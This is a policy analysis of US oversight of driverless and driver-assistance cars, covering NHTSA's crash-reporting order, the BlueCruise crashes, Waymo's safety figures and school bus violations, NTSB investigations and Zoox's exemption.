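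NHTSA's case against the one-day deadline is fairly strong. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly and immediately about the most serious crashes. The Cruise crash supports NHTSA's case because, despite the tight deadline, neither of the company's early reports mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

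The third amendment also relaxed the rules on updates, which is harder to defend. A company that learns something new about a crash in early October now has until November 15 to report it, and must do so only if it concerns one of nine listed fields. In Cruise's case, California had suspended the company's permits by October 24, more than three weeks before an update would have been due under this rule.

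Duplicate reports were another complaint. When one company developed the driving software and another operated the car, both could be required to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the second report added little and sometimes caused confusion, because it was not obvious that both described the same crash. But two reports also gave the agency two accounts to compare. A second company must still report if it has materially different information, though the company itself decides whether it does.

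NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. At the agency's wage figures, that is about $2.4 million of staff time, or an average of roughly $22,000 per company. Car companies can afford that, so cost alone is a weak reason to cut the order further.

Consumer Reports singled out the change on towing. If a Level 2 car hits a barrier and has to be towed, but no airbags deploy and nobody goes to the hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. Consumer Reports thought NHTSA should have dealt with underreporting before it reduced the requirements.

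### Ford and the BlueCruise crashes

The five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, not when the crash happens. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint, and the company cannot wait to verify the facts before reporting. The order does not require companies to look for crashes, so a company does not have to report a crash if it has received no notice of it.

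Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed this gap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise switched on. On February 24, one hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio at about 75 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 miles per hour, and two people died. The investigators found no sign that either driver or either car had braked.

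Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. It then reported both crashes to NHTSA, as the order required. The NTSB criticized Ford for having no reliable way of finding out about crashes, not for withholding what it knew.

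Throughout this period, one Ford program continuously sent the company data about BlueCruise from its cars, but not whether the airbags had deployed. It also missed the last five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and the entire trip that ended in the Philadelphia crash. A separate system automatically called 911 after the Philadelphia crash, but the crash data Ford received did not show whether BlueCruise was on. In these two cases, neither set of data was enough to identify a crash that Ford had to report. The NTSB judged that Ford's programs could send the necessary information, but that Ford had not designed them for this purpose.

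Investigators also depended on Ford for the evidence in the cars. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why. Without Ford's help reading the BlueCruise data, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether the system was on. American rules do not require cars to record whether such a system is on. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in practice captures much of the same information.

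In a statement carried by the news site ArcaMax, Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

Other carmakers' figures suggest that the problem extends well beyond Ford. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker reported more than 99, and Ford reported 35. Tesla first learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics, data that a car transmits to its maker. Ford listed telematics as the source in only two reports, and the description in one of them names the driver as the source. The NTSB concluded that carmakers probably underreport Level 2 crashes.

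Better detection probably does not explain the whole difference. Excluding every Tesla crash detected through telematics leaves about 415, still four times the next carmaker's total. Tesla owners may use the system for many more miles, or it may crash more often, but we cannot determine which from the federal data.

The notice rule also discourages carmakers from installing better crash detection. A carmaker that installs it will report more crashes and look worse in the public tables, even though it could comply fully with the order without it. The NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to alert their maker automatically to any reportable crash. Consumer Reports (2026) proposed requiring any company with the technical ability to receive data from its cars to identify and report crashes. That requirement could cover cars already on the road, though NHTSA would have to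 define "technical ability."

In May 2026, NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that the definition already covers information from any source, not only telematics. It therefore applies to a company that ignores a news story about a crash, but not to one that never hears of the crash.

Companies that run driverless fleets have less trouble learning of crashes, because their cars carry many sensors and usually transmit detailed data back. The greater risk is that a company files an incomplete report, as Cruise did.

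### What companies can withhold from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with personal information removed. A company can ask the agency to treat three fields as confidential business information: the name or version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative, in which the company describes the crash in its own words. NHTSA withholds this information until its chief counsel decides whether each claim is justified.

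The three fields are among the most useful for working out what went wrong. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three fatal-crash filings that named Tesla's systems, and asked how much the public can learn from redacted records. When a company withholds the version, readers cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or the more ambitious Full Self-Driving. When it withholds whether the car was where the system was meant to work, they cannot tell a system failure from use in the wrong place.

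The narrative is probably the most important field in a crash report, because it is where a company describes what happened after the impact. The other fields might show that a car struck a pedestrian and that she went to the hospital, but the company would use the narrative to report that the car then dragged her 20 feet.

NHTSA says it publishes the rest of the form because the police and existing crash databases already make such facts widely available. Much of a typical narrative consists of the same sort of facts, so the exception for narratives seems inconsistent with that reasoning. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that companies should rarely be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

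NHTSA sees the full reports but is not allowed to share the withheld parts with anyone else, including state governments, so a state that licenses driverless cars has to get the complete report from the company, as California now does. The transportation departments of Virginia and Texas were among those that raised concerns about publication in 2026.

### Crashes without miles

Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, states that the crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or mileage. A large, safe fleet can therefore show more crashes in the federal data than a small, dangerous one.

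To calculate crashes per mile, researchers have to clean the federal data and find the mileage elsewhere. They can do this for a robotaxi company that publishes its miles, but Level 2 driver-assistance systems are in millions of privately owned cars. Often only the manufacturer could know how far people drive with the system on, and some manufacturers may not know either.

NHTSA defends the order as a way to get early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. Waiting until then is reasonable when a crash is so strange that a single report justifies a closer look. It works less well when a defect makes ordinary crashes somewhat more common, because the agency would need a crash rate, which requires mileage, to notice the defect.

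NHTSA also objects to the burden of reporting mileage. It expects 67 companies a year to report crashes of automated driving systems. If each company also filed a monthly mileage figure, and each filing took the two hours NHTSA estimates for a crash report, this would add 1,608 hours a year, about 8% of the time the order takes now. Companies with California permits already compile such figures for the state.

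In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automated systems switched on. In 2026, it closed that recommendation and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. The recommendations that replaced it cover crash alerts and data recording but not mileage, so the NTSB is no longer pressing for mileage reports.

### Events without a crash

Under the federal order, companies do not have to report a driverless car that blocks a fire engine, runs a red light or stops on a railroad track unless there is an impact. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Crash reports filed under the order would not have revealed most of that pattern,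 because a car that delays an ambulance usually doesn't hit anything.

NHTSA can investigate such events when it learns of them from drivers' complaints, the press or other sources. In May 2026 it declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden. A near miss is also harder to define than a crash, and California had trouble with disengagement reports because companies had to judge for themselves what might have gone wrong. The difficulty of definition is a weaker argument against requiring reports of cars that block emergency vehicles, since California now requires companies to include this information when they report an immobilized car.

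The third amendment also exempted some minor crashes from reporting. If another vehicle hits a driverless car from behind, the company need not report the crash as long as the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and the crash meets none of the criteria for a five-day report. The company estimates the damage itself. NHTSA wanted to exclude cases in which someone else's mistake caused a collision with a stationary car, but the exemption also covers light rear-end collisions in which the automated car braked for no good reason.

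### The 2026 renewal

Despite these gaps, few commenters in 2026 wanted the order to end. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described it as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. NHTSA says that the Level 2 reports alone have informed numerous investigations, and that it has used the data to judge whether manufacturers design their systems for the ways people are likely to misuse them. Its renewal notice does not give the number of investigations or how many ended in recalls, so the order's effect is hard to judge. Still, the NTSB could compare Tesla's reports with Ford's and expose the problem with notice only because the order had created a public database.

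NHTSA needed the renewal because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before collecting this kind of information. Nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. OMB had last approved the order's reporting requirements on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA published its first renewal notice on March 4, 2026, and received 14 comments, most of them in favor.

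Consumer Reports supported another three years of reporting and asked for fuller narratives and a wider duty to detect crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes. It also questioned NHTSA's estimates of the reporting burden. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. The longer deadline would have delayed reports by a couple of days, while dropping Level 2 would have removed the reports that revealed Ford's problem.

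Others asked for independent verification of companies' reports. NHTSA replied that checking reports first would delay them, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. The agency could avoid the delay by taking reports at once, as it does now, and auditing a sample afterwards.

The agency rejected all the proposed changes and sent the order to OMB as it stood. In March it had asked for an "extension" of a current approval, but in its May 26 notice it asked for a "reinstatement" of a previous one. The new wording suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. If so, a company that failed to report a crash during the gap might argue that it had no duty to do so. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

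The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation and has said the public may then be able to comment on the order's nature and scope, which the agency was unwilling to reopen for the renewal.

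## Outside checks on Waymo: insurance researchers, school bus cameras and crash investigators

Waymo is the only company running driverless cars in the United States that publishes its mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Federal rules do not require Waymo to publish this figure, and the company could stop doing so at any time.

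### Waymo's own figures

Waymo says that over that distance its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

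Waymo calculates the human figure of 3.77 in several steps. It starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties it serves, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the human fleet, while a typical Waymo crash involves only one Waymo. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the first number would make it look much worse than it is. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since people crash more in dense districts. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police.

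These steps are reasonable, but the last one helps Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars do at least as well on those.

The baseline has other limits. It does not adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison cannot show whether a Waymo car is safer than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, so a fault in a recent version could easily go unnoticed in the average.

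Waymo's employees wrote the main papers behind these figures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles, and all seven researchers gave company addresses. Six of them wrote its successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Both appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* also described Waymo's results for more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but the latest peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's list covers only 56.7 million. Reviewers have approved the method, but Waymo's cars drove most of the 220 million miles after the period that paper covers.

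Anyone can check Waymo's arithmetic by downloading its mileage by area and the federal report number of every crash it counts. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for human drivers. Claims come from people who want compensation and have little reason to overlook a crash. Over 25 million miles, Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the research, and three of the first study's six authors had also written Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper.

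### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a more independent analysis in July 2026. Auto insurers provide all of the institute's funding, according to *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019), a presentation by the statistician who later led the analysis.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records. They also dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes.

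Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with human crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. Until 2025, a company had to report that to NHTSA, but few people would report it to the police. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off. They coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, met the standard, including some that the researchers marked as "maybe."

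Waymo accounted for 89 of these crashes, Cruise for 50, Zoox for 10 and other companies for 10. Without mileage from the others, the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars were driverless in 64 of the 89 crashes, over about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 million = 1.3 crashes per million miles.

In the same places and years, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag:

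900,509 ÷ 222 billion = 4.1 crashes per million miles.

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Because this estimate is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. The results varied widely by city, and they differ from Waymo's own injury-crash results, which cover a later and much longer record.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
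|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All areas studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The IIHS result for Austin means very little because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human crash rate, they would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result by around half.

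San Francisco is harder to explain. The two columns count different kinds of crash, and the share of crashes reported to the police may vary by city. The baselines probably matter too. Waymo's adjusted human baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, higher than the IIHS rate for police-reported crashes of every kind across the four cities. Central San Francisco may well be that dangerous, but an agency that relied on the 90% would be relying on Waymo's choice of adjustments. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's.

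In the study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, which eases the concern that they brake needlessly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because people fail to report about half of their crashes, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported. But Auto Service World noted that nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, which makes Waymo's injury figures look better.

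IIHS chose the measure, built the human baseline, did the analysis and published the results. But the evidence about Waymo's cars came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers coded.

Even so, Waymo would have had to falsify a great deal to produce this result. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles, and Waymo recorded 64. For Waymo to be no better, 139 crashes would have to be missing from its record, or its cars would have to have driven only about 16 million miles. It would be very hard to hide errors of that size from the police, insurers and people in the other vehicles. Smaller errors could change the 68% figure, but not the conclusion that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on these roads.

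The conclusion does not extend to other companies. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the sample, and IIHS could not tell whether that was a lot for the distance its cars had driven. When reporting mileage is voluntary, a company with a poor crash rate can keep its mileage private. Federal rules also let a company request that its crash descriptions be withheld as confidential, and withholding them would block this kind of study. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company, and Waymo supports the idea. Teoh and colleagues add that reading reports by hand is "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

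### School bus cameras in Austin

The crash data in the IIHS study end in 2024. In the fall of 2025, it emerged that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal in Texas while children are getting on or off.

The evidence came from cameras that the Austin Independent School District had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. The cameras automatically send footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that illegal passes in the district had fallen from 10,000–12,000 a year to a little over 7,000.

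On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason and lists one incident, with none reported by the manufacturer. NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

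The Atlanta incident also led Austin's school district to review its own footage. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo cars (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In a November 20 letter, Austin ISD told Waymo that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began in August (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

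According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had already traced the problem to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September and changed how they predict what other road users will do. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo decided on a fix on October 30 and installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17.

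The district complained that five of the 19 passes happened after November 5, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and refused. The last of the 19 passes was on November 14, before every car had the update, so those five do not prove that the fix failed.

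The dates raise another doubt about the November fix. Waymo linked the September software to 12 citations, the first from September 25. But the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If some of the passes happened before the faulty software was in wide use, they probably had a different cause, which the fix might not have removed.

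On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo, citing the district's count of 19 incidents and asking whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5. It had already updated them all, so the recall required no further work on the cars.

The violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had confirmed 24. Every car had the fix by November 17, so the violations after that date are the main evidence against it.

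One of them happened on January 12, 2026, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. The assistant answered "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A fifth human driver followed it, and nobody was hurt.

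The car had stopped and its system had sent a request for help, but the human assistant who was there to prevent mistakes gave a wrong answer. Waymo's recall report had described a different failure, and a software update that stopped cars from moving off on their own would not have corrected that answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it knew about had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about NHTSA's filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La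 NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

### Were Waymo's cars worse than human drivers?

Human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's violations, and Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars did better than people around school buses. The cameras record both groups in the same way, which is an advantage over crash data. But they record only violations, and a fair comparison also needs data on how often each group came across a stopped bus.

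If Austin's roughly 7,000 annual violations are spread evenly over the school year, about 3,500 fell between mid-August and mid-January, and Waymo's 24 would be about one in 150 of them. Waymo's claim that its cars did better than human drivers would then hold only if they made up more than one in 150 of the vehicles that came across a stopped bus. That seems a large share for a robotaxi company in a city of Austin's size, though its cars may be concentrated on the busiest routes. On December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The comparison would also require the number of encounters for human drivers, which would have to come from traffic counts along the bus routes.

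### Why crash statistics could not show the problem

The federal order covers only crashes, so Waymo had no duty to report the illegal passes. The order did require a report after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA received that report on January 28.

Even a complete crash record would have been slow to reveal the problem, because most illegal passes do no harm. Suppose one pass in a thousand injured a child. The 24 passes in Austin would then add 0.024 expected injury crashes to a record that already contains about 180. Waymo's injury rate would not visibly change, and its figure of 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes would stay the same. The cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a serious fault in one situation that involves children.

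Waymo stressed in its recall report that there had been no collisions. By the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The real risk must be far lower, but the evidence for that comes from American human drivers, who illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, rather than from Waymo's record.

For a licensing agency, violations of a traffic law can therefore be a better measure than a crash rate. Texas law already defined the violation, so neither Waymo nor NHTSA had to decide what counted. The school district and its contractor kept the record, and the district could publish the videos without asking Waymo. The district had held footage of Waymo's violations since August, but it had no reason to look for them and did not do so until after the incident in Atlanta.

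Other cities can't count on having such a record. The Los Angeles school district said it had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars drove well there or that nobody had recorded them. A city that licenses driverless cars could ask its schools, fire departments and bus operators to search their existing footage every few months, which would cost little compared with a new testing program.

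### Investigators with a right to the evidence

The school district could show what Waymo's cars did, but unlike federal agencies, it had no power to make the company explain why. In a letter of December 3, NHTSA demanded all video from 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it, along with any footage of the remote assistants at work. For crashes, the video had to continue until the car had come to rest, which would have covered the dragging in the Cruise case. Waymo faced daily fines if it did not answer fully, but NHTSA still relied on the company to search its own files and write the answers.

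The NTSB, which opened its investigation of the Austin incidents on January 23, 2026, can go further. Under Title 49 of the United States Code, its investigators may enter an accident site, inspect related records and equipment, and issue subpoenas, so they do not have to wait for a company to decide what is relevant. But the NTSB cannot fine anyone or order a recall, and companies and regulators can reject its recommendations.

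The NTSB relies on cooperation as well as compulsion. It makes organizations with useful knowledge parties to an investigation, and they supply documents and technical staff. In the Austin investigation, the parties are Waymo and the school district. Including Waymo makes sense because few outsiders could interpret a driverless car's logs, but it means the company helps explain its own records while under investigation. Investigators similarly needed Ford's help to read the data from its BlueCruise cars.

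The school district's cameras reduce that dependence. They showed when the Waymo car stopped and when it moved off, so investigators can check the company's account of the timing against video it did not control. The cameras could not have recorded the question to the remote assistant or the answer, so the record of that exchange presumably came from Waymo. Investigators also have no such check on what happened inside the software.

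The NTSB is also slow. It published its preliminary account in March 2026, but it had not yet determined a cause when School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) treated the assistant's mistake as the established one. The investigation was still open in November, and Waymo kept carrying passengers in the meantime. An investigation of this kind can improve the rules for future licenses, but an agency that has to decide this month whether to restrict a fleet needs evidence sooner.

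Britain has designed a similar body for self-driving vehicles. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from automated vehicles. The Act excludes establishing blame or liability from that purpose, which should make companies and witnesses more willing to talk. The inspectors' powers include searching premises, seizing vehicles and requesting documents, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords. Because inspectors can seize the car, they do not have to depend on the company to copy the right files, though they may still need its help to read them.

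The inspectors do not appear to have started work. The official text of the Act marks the section on their purpose as "prospective," meaning it is not yet in force. In January 2026 the government was still collecting views on how incident investigation should work (Gardner, *Beyond the green light*, 2026). The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Unless the government brings in the inspectors soon, Britain could have licensed driverless taxis on its roads before the inspectors have the power to investigate them.

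## The Zoox exemption and the making of national standards for driverless cars

The United States has no federal license for driverless cars. States decide who may drive on their roads, and federal law covers how vehicles are built. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set rules for brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment. A carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet these standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA checks some vehicles afterwards, usually by buying cars from dealers and testing them.

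Self-certification works because the standards include objective tests. Under the brake standard, for example, a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour must stop within 70 meters. The carmaker and the regulator can run the same test and should get the same result. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants any future standard for automated driving to include objective tests too, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements," according to TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*.

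No such test exists for driving. The standards assume a human driver licensed by a state, so a company can certify a car's equipment, add driving software of any quality and still meet every federal standard. How well the software drives depends on what other road users do, and an update can change it overnight. NHTSA can intervene if it finds a safety defect, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

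### How Zoox came to need an exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built a vehicle with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and at first certified that it met all the federal standards. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 sent the company a report listing multiple apparent violations. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards require certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even in a car that no human will drive.

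On August 4, 2025, NHTSA exempted them for demonstration purposes, on the condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards. The exemption allowed Zoox to offer free rides, and eighteen days later the company applied for the exemption it needed to charge for rides.

NHTSA could settle this dispute by looking at two vehicles, because it is easy to see whether a car has windshield wipers. It had no comparable way to check how well the vehicles drove.

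### What NHTSA waived

The commercial exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox had a fleet of 105 that month, so its fleet could grow to almost fifty times that size before the exemption ends.

NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, which cover:

- windshield defrosting and defogging
- windshield wipers and washers
- lights and reflectors
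- rear visibility
- brakes
- protection of occupants who hit the interior
- window glass
- protection of occupants in a crash

The brake standard, for instance, requires a brake pedal, which is useless in a car without a driver. Morrison says that federal standards never required a steering wheel, though some mention one indirectly. News reports still usually describe the Zoox as exempt from having one.

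The law allows an exemption on any of four grounds, and Zoox chose overall safety, as NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026) explains. The company had to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the law.

This test compares the Zoox with a compliant vehicle, not with a human driver. Since a compliant vehicle can have any driving software, passing the test does not show that the Zoox drives well. Morrison made a similar distinction when he told Reuters that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle," but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving worked properly (interview republished in Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA deals with that mainly through the conditions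 it attached to the exemption.

### The evidence Zoox submitted

Zoox's application described the vehicle, what its driving system could do and how the company would run the service. Nine appendices supported the safety argument. NHTSA asked further questions about the design, the driving system and operations, and then gave the public 30 days to comment. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of this material confidential, so the public files contain redacted versions. The files also include an owner's manual and guides for emergency crews.

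"There really was no data behind the promises," said the general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, according to *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026). Because of the redactions, the group could not know whether Zoox had given NHTSA little data or had given it data that the public could not see. In either case, outsiders could not check the finding of equal safety.

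Zoox published its safety case framework about two weeks after the decision. Waymo had driven millions of miles with test drivers before it removed them. A Zoox has no controls for a test driver, so the company relied more on simulation, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox combines simulations, closed-course tests and road data into a single figure for the total risk from hardware, software and operations. It compares that figure with public data on human crashes and deaths, adjusted for the roads and conditions in which its vehicles operate. It aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers.

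A simulation is only as good as its assumptions, so Zoox compares its predictions with what happens on the road. One of its vice presidents told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in them. Whether that is justified depends on the kind of harm. At the human rate in the insurance institute's study of Waymo, 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, people would have about 12 crashes in 3 million miles. If Zoox's vehicles were no safer than that, they would have six or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a count that low would be fairly good evidence. (The study did not include Las Vegas, where the true rate may differ.)

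Deaths are much rarer. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without a death are compatible with a rate as high as one per million miles. The American average is a little over one per 100 million, so the vehicles could be around 80 times deadlier than average and still have caused no deaths so far. Zoox therefore has to base its claims about deaths almost entirely on its simulations and on what it infers from less serious crashes.

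Axios points out that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Publishing it still helps because outsiders can now dispute specific assumptions, but they could have done so more effectively during the comment period, before NHTSA decided.

### Permission in stages

Over the two years of the exemption, NHTSA will set Zoox's operating rules through "Operational Authorizations," which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox starts under an initial authorization and can later ask for changes, which might include operating in more places or in harder conditions.

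The law firm Baker Donelson summarizes the conditions in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times. It may not carry children under eight without an older companion or operate in adverse weather. It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and send it video and police reports after incidents. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and Zoox must be able to take every vehicle out of service if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management adds that Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles run.

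Zoox must also report events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations every month, whereas the federal reporting order covers only crashes. If police cited a Zoox for driving past a stopped school bus, NHTSA would learn of it within weeks, but it might not learn of a violation that no officer or camera caught.

NHTSA could impose these conditions only because the vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. Waymo's robotaxis have ordinary controls and need no exemption, so Waymo does not have to accept similar terms, although its fleet is far larger. NHTSA may lose this power over Zoox too. It is rewriting most of the standards it waived, and says in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. If so, a company like Zoox could go back to certifying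 its own vehicles, and the monthly reports would stop unless NHTSA had found another legal basis for them.

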